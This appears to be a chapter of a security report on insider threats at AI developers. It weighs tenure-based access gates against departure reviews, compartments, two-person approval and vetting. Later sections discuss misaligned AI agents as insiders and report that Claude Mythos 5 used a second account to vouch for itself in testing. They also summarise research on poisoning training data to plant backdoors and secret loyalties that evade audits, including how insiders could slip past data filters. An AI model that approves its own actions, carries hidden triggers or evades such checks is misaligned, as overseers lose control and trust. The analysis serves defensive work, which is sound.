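Research on a larger number of cases suggests that thieves often take files when they are about to leave. Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division keeps a database of insider crimes, drawn from court documents, Justice Department press releases and the media. Collins, Spooner and colleagues (2013), in *Spotlight On*, selected 29 of its more than 700 cases. In each, an insider had used computers or networks to steal intellectual property, such as source code or designs, from an organisation in the United States to benefit one abroad. The researchers excluded thefts of classified and export-controlled information, so these are mostly commercial thefts, unlike the cases in the American espionage studies.

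Most of the insiders stole while still employed, but shortly before resigning or taking another job. CERT's wider research on intellectual property found that most thieves act within 30 days before or after leaving. Nearly all of the 29 wanted to help a competitor or start a business. Of these insiders, 26 planned the theft before taking anything, though not necessarily before they were hired. The study did not measure how long people had worked for their employers before they stole.

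More than 70% of the insiders in thefts that benefited foreign organisations were scientists or engineers, compared with 21% in thefts that benefited American ones. An AI developer's research staff therefore resemble the first group in occupation, though these figures don't show how likely any one of them is to steal. Thefts for foreign organisations cost the victim four times as much on average.

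Foreign organisations were involved in, or at least knew about, 18 of the 29 thefts. In six of those 18, they contacted the insider first and provided money or technical help. In the other 11 of the 29, the insider approached the foreign organisation and apparently received no help with the theft. Ding's case is hard to place in either group, because his emails with Rongshu began after he had started copying, and there is no public evidence that Rongshu asked him for Google's files.

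Many of the insiders took material that they had no permission to see. Collins and colleagues could determine the level of access in 21 cases:

- 11 insiders had permission to view what they stole.
- Six had accounts on the organisation's systems but no permission to view the stolen material.
- Four had no authorised access to the systems at all, and relied on bribery, stolen passwords or deception.

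A time gate changes when someone receives permission, so it would have made little difference in the last ten cases unless the organisation had also enforced its permissions better. Collins and colleagues found at least 14 cases in which technical controls should have kept the insider from information they did not need.

An insider who has not yet qualified for access could also get around a gate by recruiting a colleague who has. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) describes a profile that CERT calls the "ambitious leader", who recruits other insiders for a larger purpose. Nineteen of the 29 cases fitted this profile.

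### Why checks at departure can work better

An employee who steals files for a new job usually has no reason to do so until that job is a real possibility, so a check at hiring or at month 24 will probably come too early. A check when she leaves comes when theft is most likely, and by then there may be evidence, such as a large download or a message to a competitor.

It also affects far fewer people at once. If a company has 1,000 engineers and 200 leave and are replaced each year, a 24-month gate would keep up to 400 engineers waiting at any time. Only about 17 would be in their last month of waiting, and most of the checks on their records would not interrupt them.

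Collins and colleagues describe a product development director at a manufacturer who resigned abruptly a few weeks after a business trip. During the trip, a co-worker had noticed his unusual interest in a foreign competitor. The company examined his laptop and found 44 gigabytes of unauthorised data. Authorities then found a drive containing the company's formulas in his luggage as he tried to leave the country. He had never worked on some of the products involved.

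Collins and colleagues recommend keeping records of access to critical files for at least a month and reviewing them when someone resigns. *Insider Threat Control* (Hanley and Montelibano, 2011) proposes using centralised logs to detect copying around the time an employee leaves. But a month of records would have missed most of what Ding took. His main series of uploads ended almost eight months before he resigned, and only the December copying, which Google had already detected, fell inside the 30-day window.

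Another CERT case has the same problem. An engineer at a car manufacturer downloaded design specifications nearly two years before he left and used them to look for work at competitors. He accepted an offer about 18 months later and kept working at the manufacturer for another two months. The night before he left for good, he copied thousands more documents. He sent his resignation letter two weeks later, so a review triggered by it would have started when he was already abroad.

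CERT's 30-day figure may also exaggerate how closely theft clusters around departure. A resignation gives a company a reason to review the employee's records, so it is more likely to catch someone who copied files last week than someone who did it two years ago. If it keeps only a month of records, it may be unable to find the older theft. Thieves who know about the review can also copy early, just as infiltrators can wait for a gate to open. A review that covers several years is harder to evade, but the company has to store the records and notice slow copying in them.

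A check at departure does little against an insider who stays. One senior research engineer in the CERT cases sold trade secrets to a foreign organisation for more than five years and received over $150,000. His employer found out only after interviewing a job applicant who had worked for that organisation. An agent like Montes, who intended to keep her post as long as possible, would not have triggered a departure check either. To catch such people, a company has to look for signs of theft throughout their employment.

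Timing is also critical for model weights. If an engineer copies the weights on Monday and resigns on Friday, a review the following week might identify her, but it would not recover a copy she had already sent abroad. The developer could withdraw her access as soon as she gave notice, which would prevent any later copying through her own account. It would still need a way to stop the copy on Monday, when it did not know she was leaving.

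### No confirmed infiltrator behind a formal gate

None of the people in these cases is known to have joined an AI developer in order to steal and then waited out a formal tenure rule. Ding is the only one convicted of stealing from an AI developer, and the evidence suggests he decided to steal after he joined.

This is weak evidence that such infiltrators do not exist. AI developers have held such valuable models for only a few years, and an infiltrator who joined one in January 2025 would not pass a 24-month gate until January 2027. Montes spied for 16 years before her arrest. Someone who copied the weights unnoticed would not appear in court records, and a company that discovered the theft might keep it quiet.

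Court records may also be a poor guide to when an insider's intentions began, as Rocha's case showed. To convict someone of stealing trade secrets, prosecutors must prove what the defendant intended at the time of the theft, not why they took the job. An engineer who had planned a theft before applying would have good reason to tell the court that the idea came later.

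## Graduated access in security standards for AI developers

No infiltrator is publicly known to have waited out a tenure rule at an AI developer, but the people who write security standards for these companies expect foreign states to try to place agents there. Two reports from RAND and a standard from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI developers, all recommend graduated access, with stricter checks for more sensitive jobs. None of the personnel measures they list requires employees to serve a minimum period before getting access.

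### Where insiders come in

RAND (2024) introduced the Security Levels in its report on protecting model weights. Each level represents the strongest kind of attacker that a system could probably stop. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, two of them specialists in insider threats.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts |
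| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies, which can each run more than 100 a year |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities |

RAND excludes insiders from the threats it considers at SL2, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A developer could therefore meet every SL2 requirement without any serious defence against its own staff. At SL3, RAND groups disgruntled employees with criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment. An infiltrator sent by a foreign intelligence service would usually be part of an SL4 or SL5 operation, so a company that has reached only SL3 should not count on stopping one.

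### Fewer people, and less that each can take

At SL3, RAND emphasizes reducing the number of people who can access the weights. At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a channel that limits how much data comes out. At most 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 may make copies. Permissions expire unless someone renews them, and copying a full model also requires approval from several people, including a senior executive.

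Capping the number of people with access reduces the risk even if no infiltrator is detected. In the worked example, a 24-month gate with 5% monthly detection reduced the expected number of infiltrators among 100 people with access from 0.2 to 0.09. Cutting the group to 20 people would reduce it to 0.04 without a gate. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of authorised people falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

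RAND also suggests limiting how much each person can take. In one example, each approved researcher may extract one gigabyte of output a month. Some models take up a terabyte, so a researcher who used the whole allowance to steal one would need about 83 years. RAND advises assuming that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its full size, partly because compressed weights still work fairly well. That reduces the time to about eight years for one researcher and 20 months for five working together.

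A limit on everyone's combined output would leave groups with nothing to gain from working together. RAND's example of such a limit is 1% of the size of the weights per year. For a terabyte model this is about 10 gigabytes, less than one researcher's annual allowance in the other example, so a company would have to decide which limit it could work under. Both limits slow down the theft itself, whereas a time gate only delays its start.

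For the people who remain, RAND recommends background checks at hiring, and extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights or other sensitive systems. At SL4 it adds a programme modelled on the one the US government uses for people who work with nuclear weapons, with help from counterintelligence agencies if possible. It also suggests occasional integrity tests. RAND says it is unclear how well these tests predict misconduct, but some seem to deter it.

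RAND also suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server that no employee has reason to use, and raising an alarm if anyone opens it. Such a trap could tempt an infiltrator to reveal herself in a way that ordinary work does not. However, many experts believe these traps are ineffective, and a patient insider who expects legitimate access in a year has little reason to touch one.

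RAND does use delay at SL4, but for code changes. At least 24 hours must pass between an engineer proposing a change to the software that controls access to the weights and the change taking effect. This gives several people time to notice and block it, and prevents an attacker who controls a few employees' computers from proposing and approving a change overnight. A day is enough because reviewers have a specific change to examine, as people did when Debian released the altered XZ library in stages.

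### Compartments

A model's weights are a few very large files, but a company's methods for training models can be in code, documents, messages and people's memories. Some methods are simple enough to explain in a short conversation, so a limit on data would not protect them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts RAND's five levels to these methods. Its main defence is to divide the company's secrets into compartments and let each employee see only the ones she needs for her work.

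In one of their examples, a training team has found a recipe that greatly reduces the computing power needed to train a model. A researcher on the team that prepares training data needs to know how the recipe depends on the data. Under their recommendations, her access would work differently at each level:

- At level 2, the company follows an informal need-to-know rule, and a manager could simply decide what to tell her.
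- At level 3, the recipe has its own codeword and a list of authorised people. If she is not on the list, the software refuses her request and records it.
- At level 4, the recipe has its own encryption keys. If she is authorised to open a file, the operating system tags any copy she makes and blocks her from saving it to an unapproved device.
- At level 5, she can belong to only one of the most sensitive compartments at a time. She would have to transfer after a formal review, or two people would have to carry approved information across on storage media that they check before and after.

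A transfer at level 5 may also involve a cooling-off period, the closest thing to a time gate in either RAND report. It applies to anyone who changes compartments, however long they have worked at the developer. An insider who moved from team to team to collect several secrets would face a new wait each time.

Compartments limit what an insider can take without anyone having to judge her loyalty. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider them the primary structural defence against planted operatives at level 4, since such people are hard to detect. Compartments can also remove the advantage of sending several infiltrators. If the company splits the material among four compartments and the adversary needs all four parts, all four infiltrators have to last. If each has an independent 5% chance of being detected each month, the chance that all four last 24 months is about 0.7%, compared with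 29% for a single infiltrator. With 2% monthly detection, the chance for all four is about 14%, and with no detection they all succeed unless one gives up. Compartments therefore work much better with monitoring.

This calculation assumes that one part is worth little without the others, but a single good training method could save a competitor a lot of money. Some people also have to see several parts, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas and senior managers have to choose between them. An infiltrator who does her job well may be promoted into one of these positions, as Montes became the leading Cuba analyst at her agency.

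Strict compartments are also hard on honest staff. At level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include a ban on remote work with protected methods, travel restrictions, and possibly living quarters at or near the site. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that strong measures would be costly but disagreed about whether protecting the secrets was worth the cost. If the restrictions drove away honest researchers faster than infiltrators, they would raise the share of infiltrators on staff in the same way as a long wait for access.

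### Two-person authorisation

Compartments restrict what a person can see, while two-person authorisation restricts what she can do alone. Suppose an engineer wants to copy a model to a new data centre:

1. She submits a request that names the model, the destination and the reason.
2. The system holds the request and sends it to a second authorised person.
3. He checks that the work is genuine, then approves or refuses it.
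4. If he approves, the system makes the copy and records both names.

A company can enforce the rule by splitting an encryption key between two people so that neither can unlock the weights alone. Thiergart and colleagues propose this as one option in the SL5 Standard, and require at least one of the two to have passed the highest level of vetting. They also want two authorised people to be present at all times in any area where staff can reach protected systems. This second rule covers actions that no approval system would detect, such as tampering with a machine.

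The benefit of a second person is large even if vetting has failed. In the worked example with no detection, about 0.31% of the people who passed the gate were infiltrators. If the company picks two people at random from everyone who passed, the chance that both are infiltrators is about 1 in 100,000. The company does not need to know which employees are loyal, as long as most are and the second person does the job properly.

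An insider might recruit the second person, though. The leaders recruited colleagues in most of the thefts that Collins and colleagues studied, and a helper may not even know about the theft. One accomplice is enough if an engineer can choose her own approver. But if the system chooses at random among 99 colleagues, it will pick her accomplice only about 1% of the time, and the rest of the time she will have shown a suspicious request to an honest colleague.

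The US government guidance that the SL5 Standard builds on also suggests rotating who approves requests, to make collusion harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend rotation and compulsory holidays at level 4 because a temporary replacement may notice something wrong. But rotation requires more people who can do each sensitive job, which conflicts with keeping that number small.

Approving requests without reading them is probably a more common problem than collusion. Nearly all requests are legitimate, so an approver who never reads them will almost always be right and will save time. Even a conscientious reviewer can miss a carefully prepared attack, as Collin did with Jia Tan's code. A company could test its approvers by occasionally sending them a request they should refuse. RAND's recommendations for SL3 already include giving outside testers employee credentials, so these testers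 could submit such requests without the approvers knowing they were tests.

RAND also warns that two-person rules fail if people can bypass them, for example with a command that forces a change through or by a second route to the same files. Companies often want an emergency override because waiting for a second person can be dangerous when a system needs immediate attention, but an insider who can declare an emergency could then act alone.

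The rule also slows work down. Keeping one person in a secure room around the clock takes at least 4.2 full-time employees working 40 hours a week. Keeping two there takes at least 8.4, and all of them need the highest level of vetting. The burden is lighter when the rule applies to requests, because a second person is needed only for sensitive actions. A new engineer can start useful work in her first week, whereas a 24-month gate would keep her from doing that work.

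### The five sensitivity levels of the SL5 Standard

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard for an AI developer close to automating its own research. They assume an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. If a two-year wait cost such an adversary $1 million, as in the earlier example, that would be 0.1% of the maximum budget.

The standard, still a preliminary draft, assigns every position in the company a Sensitivity Level from SenL-1 to SenL-5. The level depends on how much access the position gives to the most capable models and the systems that protect them, and determines how the company treats the person who holds it.

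| Level | Vetting | Monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form and basic checks, repeated every 18 months at SenL-1 | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement and acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | More thorough | More intensive | Also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds verified interviews with the employee and referees | More intensive again | Also report travel and acknowledge the two-person rule |
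| SenL-5 | Same kinds of interview, repeated every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of work on compartmented systems | Also follow special rules for handling weights and accept restrictions after leaving |

Only people at SenL-5 may enter the most secure areas without an escort. Even a SenL-4 employee needs someone from SenL-5 to accompany her.

These controls don't require a minimum length of service. Thiergart and colleagues leave the exact criteria for each level to a separate document, but the standard itself bases access on the job and the vetting. An engineer hired straight into a SenL-5 post could in principle get access as soon as she passed vetting. She might get some of it sooner, because the standard allows provisional access during vetting if the company applies other controls.

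Basing access levels on the job has an advantage over basing them on tenure because access then follows what the work requires. An employee who moves to a less sensitive post should lose the access that went with the old one, and a promotion to a higher level triggers new screening. Under a pure time gate, she would keep qualifying for more access even if her work didn't require it.

The vetting depends heavily on answers from employees and their referees, a weakness that Rocha and Montes exploited. The disclosure form is modelled on the US government's security clearance form, but a private company has fewer sources for checking the answers than the government does.

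Regular rescreening is most useful against offenders who act slowly. SenL-5 allows 13 months between screenings, about twice the six months that RAND suggests at SL3, although the two screenings may differ in depth. If an employee turned against the developer and copied the weights a month later, the chance of a scheduled screening in between would be about 8% with the longer interval and 17% with the shorter one. Under the standard, warnings from continuous monitoring can also trigger a new screening, which would help if the employee did something noticeable before copying the weights.

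Thiergart and colleagues call their framework the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation" of government clearances but doubt that it is enough. They ask whether companies will need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. They also leave open how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard and how much monitoring is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

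Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, suggest giving developers more access to government vetting programmes. This is one of their options under voluntary cooperation, the approach that would burden companies least but also improve security least. Judging by the Cuban cases, intelligence about foreign agents might help a developer more than clearances would.

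Specialists seem to consider other gaps more urgent than vetting. For *AI Security Priorities*, researchers asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank areas of work. Personnel vetting was on the agenda but not among the ten areas they rated most important. Those ten included protected hardware for storing weights and encryption for models in use, which would guard against disloyal staff as well as hackers. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security services, although independent reviewers checked the paper for bias.

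### What developers have adopted

Contributors to these recommendations include Anthropic's deputy head of information security and OpenAI's head of information security, though Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in the standard. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. It has not announced that any developer has made that decision.

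According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at leading developers falls short of SL5 and is likely to do so until after AI research reaches important thresholds of automation. This does not show which level any particular company has reached. Many of the experts RAND interviewed in 2024 thought companies had already adopted many of the recommended measures, especially at the lower levels, which offer the least protection against insiders.

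The public details about individual companies, such as OpenAI's separate storage of weights and Anthropic's monitoring of employees, do not include the number of people who can copy a model's weights. That number would be among the most useful facts for judging insider risk. A developer might reasonably keep the names secret, but an adversary would learn much less from the number alone.

### Vetting foreign staff

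According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), the US Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 that it would need a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so employees' access depended on their nationality. Because Anthropic had no way to screen its users by nationality, it suspended access to the models worldwide. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June, after about two weeks of negotiation.

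Officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees from working with the most advanced models at American companies. Such a ban would exclude a large part of the workforce. Just Security cites an estimate that, as of 2023, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. Among researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024, 38% had earned their first degree in China. Some researchers who could not work in America would presumably work for its competitors, and China actively recruits foreign researchers.

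The security case for treating foreign staff differently is that their governments may have more ways to pressure them, for example through relatives at home. But citizenship is a poor substitute for vetting. Myers, Montes and Rocha were all US citizens when they got access to secrets, so a rule against foreigners would not have stopped any of them. An intelligence service that knew of such a rule could recruit citizens instead.

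Just Security recommends adapting the access controls that other industries have used for decades to comply with US export rules. Under these rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Companies that handle such technology therefore write plans that specify who may see it and under what conditions. Some of the rules already cover not only nationality but also whether someone regularly travels to certain countries, has continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, or does business there.

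Under graduated access, an AI developer would vet employees according to the risk their access poses. Most would need only a check of their legal status and official watch lists. Those who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would be asked about their foreign contacts. The few who could move the weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the deepest checks. Just Security points to the SL5 Standard as a similar proposal.

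Asking about contacts is fairer than a ban, but it will still affect some researchers more than others. A researcher with parents in China would report continuing contact with Chinese nationals, while an American colleague recruited by China might report none. Asking also depends on honest answers, and Bishop did not answer honestly about his Chinese lover.

Export licences can also impose a wait. Each application covers one employee, who must stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. Chinese nationals have no exception comparable to the one for citizens of partner countries. The government's policy is to refuse them licences to see military technical data, so Just Security expects that companies may have to exclude some employees from certain weapons-related tests. Just Security would still let those employees use the models for other work.

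State law can also limit what a company may find out about applicants. In California, where most leading developers are based, an employer that hires an outside investigator to prepare a background report must tell the applicant what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the applicant request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because the subject of a counterintelligence assessment should not receive it.

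A presidential memorandum of June 2026 may offer a way round this. It directs defence, energy and intelligence agencies to form partnerships with AI companies, in which the agencies may help with vetting. The government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. Just Security also suggests that Congress could override the state procedures for a narrow set of jobs.

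Under both proposals, honest applicants would lose the chance that California's rules give them to see a mistake in a report and challenge it. A researcher whom the government confused with somebody else might lose a job because of a secret recommendation and never find out why. An independent appeal, heard by someone with access to the evidence, would reduce this risk without showing the file to a possible spy.

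RAND's strictest benchmark, level 5, goes further than Just Security would. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would limit the most sensitive methods to people cleared by a single country, with no routine sharing with foreign staff. They say protection against the most capable states would probably require this, but leave companies to decide whether the secrets justify it. If the 70% figure is even roughly right, a company that applied the rule widely would struggle to find enough researchers.

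### AI agents as insiders

AI agents that write code and run experiments inside a developer can have wider access than many employees. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned or compromised models as a distinct form of insider threat. Such models might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company. Their draft standard includes no measures specifically for these models, but many defences against spies would also restrain them. For example, a physical limit on how much data can leave a building works whether a person or a model is sending it. The standard also keeps experiments run by AI in confined environments, separate from the machines that hold the model weights.

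Waiting periods are poorly suited to these agents. A human infiltrator gives up years of her life and risks prison, but a model may lose nothing by waiting, so a longer gate might not deter it. It is also unclear whether a new version of a model should get credit for the time earlier versions served. If a developer replaced its main model every six months, no version would complete a 24-month gate on its own. If the developer let each version inherit the previous one's record, it would be assuming that further training had not changed the model's behaviour, which the gate is supposed to establish.

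On the other hand, a developer can observe a model much more closely than it can observe an employee. It can record everything the model does and test it in thousands of situations before giving it access. A thousand copies working for a month would produce about 83 years of combined experience. But identical copies share flaws, so this is much weaker evidence than the records of a thousand different people. If the model behaved well only when the stakes were low, every copy would do the same. Such tests, like an engineer's two years of good work, would be better evidence of competence and consistency than of intentions.

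Two copies of one model should not count as two people for authorisation, because whatever led the first to make a harmful request could lead the second to approve it. During testing, Claude Mythos 5 used a second account to vouch for itself. A human approver or a different model would be more independent, but a person approving hundreds of an agent's requests a day is likely to stop reading them.

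AI agents can weaken compartments without hostile intent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase could reveal protected material to a user not permitted to see it. To prevent this, a developer could give the assistant only the permissions of the person using it. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked better permission systems for AI agents third in importance, well ahead of vetting people.

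## What time gates can do for weights, training pipelines and oversight roles

The table compares the insiders from the earlier cases. The security standards for AI developers are missing because they describe defences, not people.

| Who | Length of wait | Cost of waiting | What others observed meanwhile | What exposed them | Could anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sockpuppets under Wikipedia's 30-day rule | At least 30 days | 500 edits | Public edits | Usually misbehaviour after passing, then connection logs | Yes |
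| Eostrix | 2 years | 22,000 edits, many of them automated | Useful patrolling and reports | One arbitrator's investigation | Eostrix never got the rights |
| Jia Tan | 28 months | More than 500 patches | Useful code and translations | Slow logins | Mostly, since few finished systems had the altered version |
| 83 Americans who took defence material | Mostly none planned | None, as they were earning a salary | Worrying or changed behaviour in 32 cases | Often an undercover agent or informant | Not once they had passed it on |
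| Myers, Montes and Rocha | 9 months to 8 years | Little, as the US government paid them | Good work and clean vetting | Outside intelligence and undercover agents | No |
| Linwei Ding | 36 months, apparently unplanned | None, as Google paid him | Ordinary work | Later copying, then a conference appearance | No |

Most of these people did useful work for a long time, and very little of what others saw in that time gave them away. The backdoor itself exposed Jia Tan, and the search for Montes began with intelligence about Cuba. Waiting also cost little, especially for people whose targets were paying them.

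There were exceptions. Eostrix failed just before getting administrator rights, because an arbitrator was already investigating. Buchanan, an airman, gave himself away by impatiently contacting foreign embassies before his clearance came through. Colleagues often noticed something odd about the Americans who turned, but many of those people already had the access they needed.

The table cannot show how often gates work, because it leaves out anyone who gave up because of a wait and anyone who waited, succeeded and escaped notice. It does show how much depends on whether the harm is reversible. Wikipedia can catch a sockpuppet after a bad edit and reverse the edit, but an AI developer may be unable to undo the harm an insider does.

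### Model weights

A thief has to copy the weights only once, and the developer cannot get the copy back. A control on weights therefore has to work before the theft.

AI companies replace their best models within months, so a time gate may keep an infiltrator away from a given model until it is out of date, but she isn't waiting for a particular model. If a developer finishes a new one every six months, an engineer with a 24-month wait misses four models and then gets access to the fifth, which is presumably the best of them.

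*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, cites a UK government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks were doubling at least every four months. If that continued for 24 months, the fifth model would be 64 times as capable as the first by that measure. If the value of the prize in the deterrence condition above grew at the same rate, about 19% a month, the infiltrator's expected gain would rise by about 12% for every month she waited, even after a 1% monthly discount and a 5% monthly detection rate.

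This is probably too pessimistic. The value of the theft to a rival state depends on how much better the stolen model is than its own, and its own models also improve during the wait. If the gap stays the same, the theft is worth as much as before, but the developer gains two years in which this particular infiltrator cannot access the weights. If the rival is catching up, the theft is worth less after the wait, which strengthens the case for the gate.

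Stolen models also go out of date. A thief who copies one in month 24 may have a leading model for only six months. If she still has access then, she can copy the newer model too, so the developer should care about when access ends as well as when it starts.

A developer could also apply the delay to the model instead of the employee. If most staff could work only with weights at least six months old, a thief among them would get an outdated model however long she had worked there, and only the team working on the newest model would need an exemption. This would not help with a model that remained dangerous after a better one replaced it.

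*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that the most capable and dangerous models are probably those that companies use only internally, including versions that researchers use for testing and that have no safeguards. It recommends that companies keep an inventory of these models and give the riskier ones stronger protection. A time gate that covers only the newest public model would leave these internal models exposed.

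A rule about employees' length of service also leaves out contractors. The essay says that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Such a rule would not have stopped the group, although reaching a model is not the same as copying its weights.

For weights, the best-supported defence is to require a second approver, keep the number of authorised people small and limit how much each can extract. These controls can stop copied weights from leaving, and they work equally well against infiltrators and turned insiders.

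Access should also expire when someone changes role or stops using it. RAND recommends that permissions lapse unless someone renews them. The evidence that expiry stops insiders is indirect. Employees tend to accumulate permissions they no longer need, and one Wikipedia administrator's account still had powers worth stealing after about eight years of very little use. A developer could withdraw access to the weights after 30 days without use and require a new approval to restore it. An infiltrator could keep her access by opening the files every few weeks, but she would need a plausible reason each time and would leave a record.

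Logs are less useful for weights, because they can identify a thief but can't recover the model. Observed work is the weakest of the four controls, since an engineer's code is almost no evidence of whether she will copy a file.

### Training pipelines

Sabotage may appeal to a state that has little left to steal. In *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) argued that if China caught up with the United States in AI, each side would have a much stronger incentive to sabotage the other's models. An insider could do this through the training pipeline without opening the weights. As with XZ Utils, the insider could hide a small amount of harmful work among a lot of useful work, and it might go unnoticed for a long time.

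Researchers have tried to measure how small that part can be. In October 2025, a team including the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest experiment of this kind, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The team trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights). They added a few poisoned documents to the training data to create a backdoor, which in a model is a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. Here, the trigger made the model write gibberish.

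Attacks with 250 poisoned documents worked on models of every size tested, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest models, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would have made larger models harder to poison.

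Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, though. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, more training on clean data gradually weakened a different backdoor.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, showed that a more dangerous backdoor could survive. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training data, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt containing the trigger. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the attacker's command at least once for 93% of the prompts, compared with 52% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13% for one with 600 million.

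With a different kind of trigger, the largest model's figure was only 10.5%, but that model still sometimes produced the command when poisoned text made up 1 part in 200,000 of its data. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never misbehaved, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests of ability. Larger models have been more vulnerable so far, but leading models are far larger than any of these, so the trend might not continue.

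Both experiments assume an outsider who can only plant text where a developer might collect it, but insiders have better opportunities. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that most post-training data comes from private sources, so an attacker usually needs inside access to poison it. An insider can also study the filters meant to remove bad data. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that AI companies underestimate this risk.

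These findings weaken the case for time gates. An engineer who prepares training data could add 250 poisoned documents in her first month. A gate could prevent this only by denying her all access to the data, and then she could not do her job. Outsiders who poison public web pages do not have to pass the gate.

#### Finding the harm afterwards

Examining the finished model does not reliably reveal the damage. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to have a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation. The models were trained to encourage users towards extreme actions that would benefit one politician, but only under narrow conditions. They did this in about 70% of test conversations that met those conditions and very rarely in others.

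Lamerton and Roger then tried to detect the loyalty by giving the models text and reading their replies. Five techniques found nothing, even with prompts based on the circumstances that triggered the behaviour. When the prompts were instead based on which politician the models favoured, the most successful technique worked in 17% of attempts on one model, and most did worse. A real investigator would be unlikely to know the politician at the start.

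An AI agent did better in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). It audited 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained not to confess. The agent could make ten guesses about each model. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs through ordinary conversation and in 58% with the best additional tool, though that tool gave little advantage on the models that were hardest to audit. The agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, so a newer model might do better, but a developer still can't treat a clean audit as proof that a model is loyal.

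Checking the training data seems more promising. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate how concerning 100 random examples from each dataset were. Five of the seven examples with the highest rating were poisoned when poisoned examples made up an eighth of the data, and one of three was when they made up about 3%. These samples are tiny, but a single suspicious example could be enough to start an investigation.

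Random checks would fail if poisoned documents were as rare as they were in the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest models. If all documents were about the same length, an auditor would have to read around 620,000 of them to expect to find one poisoned document.

Even a filter that checks every document will miss some poisoned text. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that if a filter catches 99.9% of it, an attacker would need a thousand times as much. For a very large model, that would still be only about 0.0003% of the training data.

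An insider would find this harder than an outsider. To get 250 documents past the filter, she would have to submit about 250,000, and the filter would flag nearly all of them. If the company records who added each document, anyone who investigates the flagged ones would trace them to her. She would do better to learn how the filter works and write documents that it misses. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend keeping the filters' design confidential and dividing the work on them among separate teams.

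#### Records and approvals

Records of who changed what are probably the most valuable control for a pipeline, but the company has to keep them for a long time. Suppose an engineer poisons some data in month 3. The company trains a model on it in month 9, releases the model in month 12 and discovers the problem in month 21. Investigators would need records from 18 months earlier. If she had waited to pass a 24-month gate before poisoning the data, the same delay would put the discovery in month 42, and investigators would need all 42 months of records to review her whole time at the company.

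Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could also pass its loyalty to its successors, since developers increasingly train new models on text written by earlier ones. They recommend recording which model produced each piece of synthetic data. Without that record, a company that found a backdoor in one model might not know which others might also be compromised.

A training run is harder to verify than an ordinary software build. Malka could look for the XZ backdoor by building the program twice and comparing the results, but two training runs usually produce different weights even when nobody has tampered with them. Banerjee and Aarne want more research into training that outsiders can repeat exactly. For now, a company can at least record a digital fingerprint of the finished weights and check that it is running the model it approved.

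A second approver should examine changes to the data and training code from an employee's first day, and just as carefully once the employee is a veteran. The company could test these reviewers and its filters by planting samples it knows are bad. If it wants a delay, it could hold each new batch of data for a few days while people and software examine it. This would copy the staged release that gave Freund time to find the XZ backdoor.

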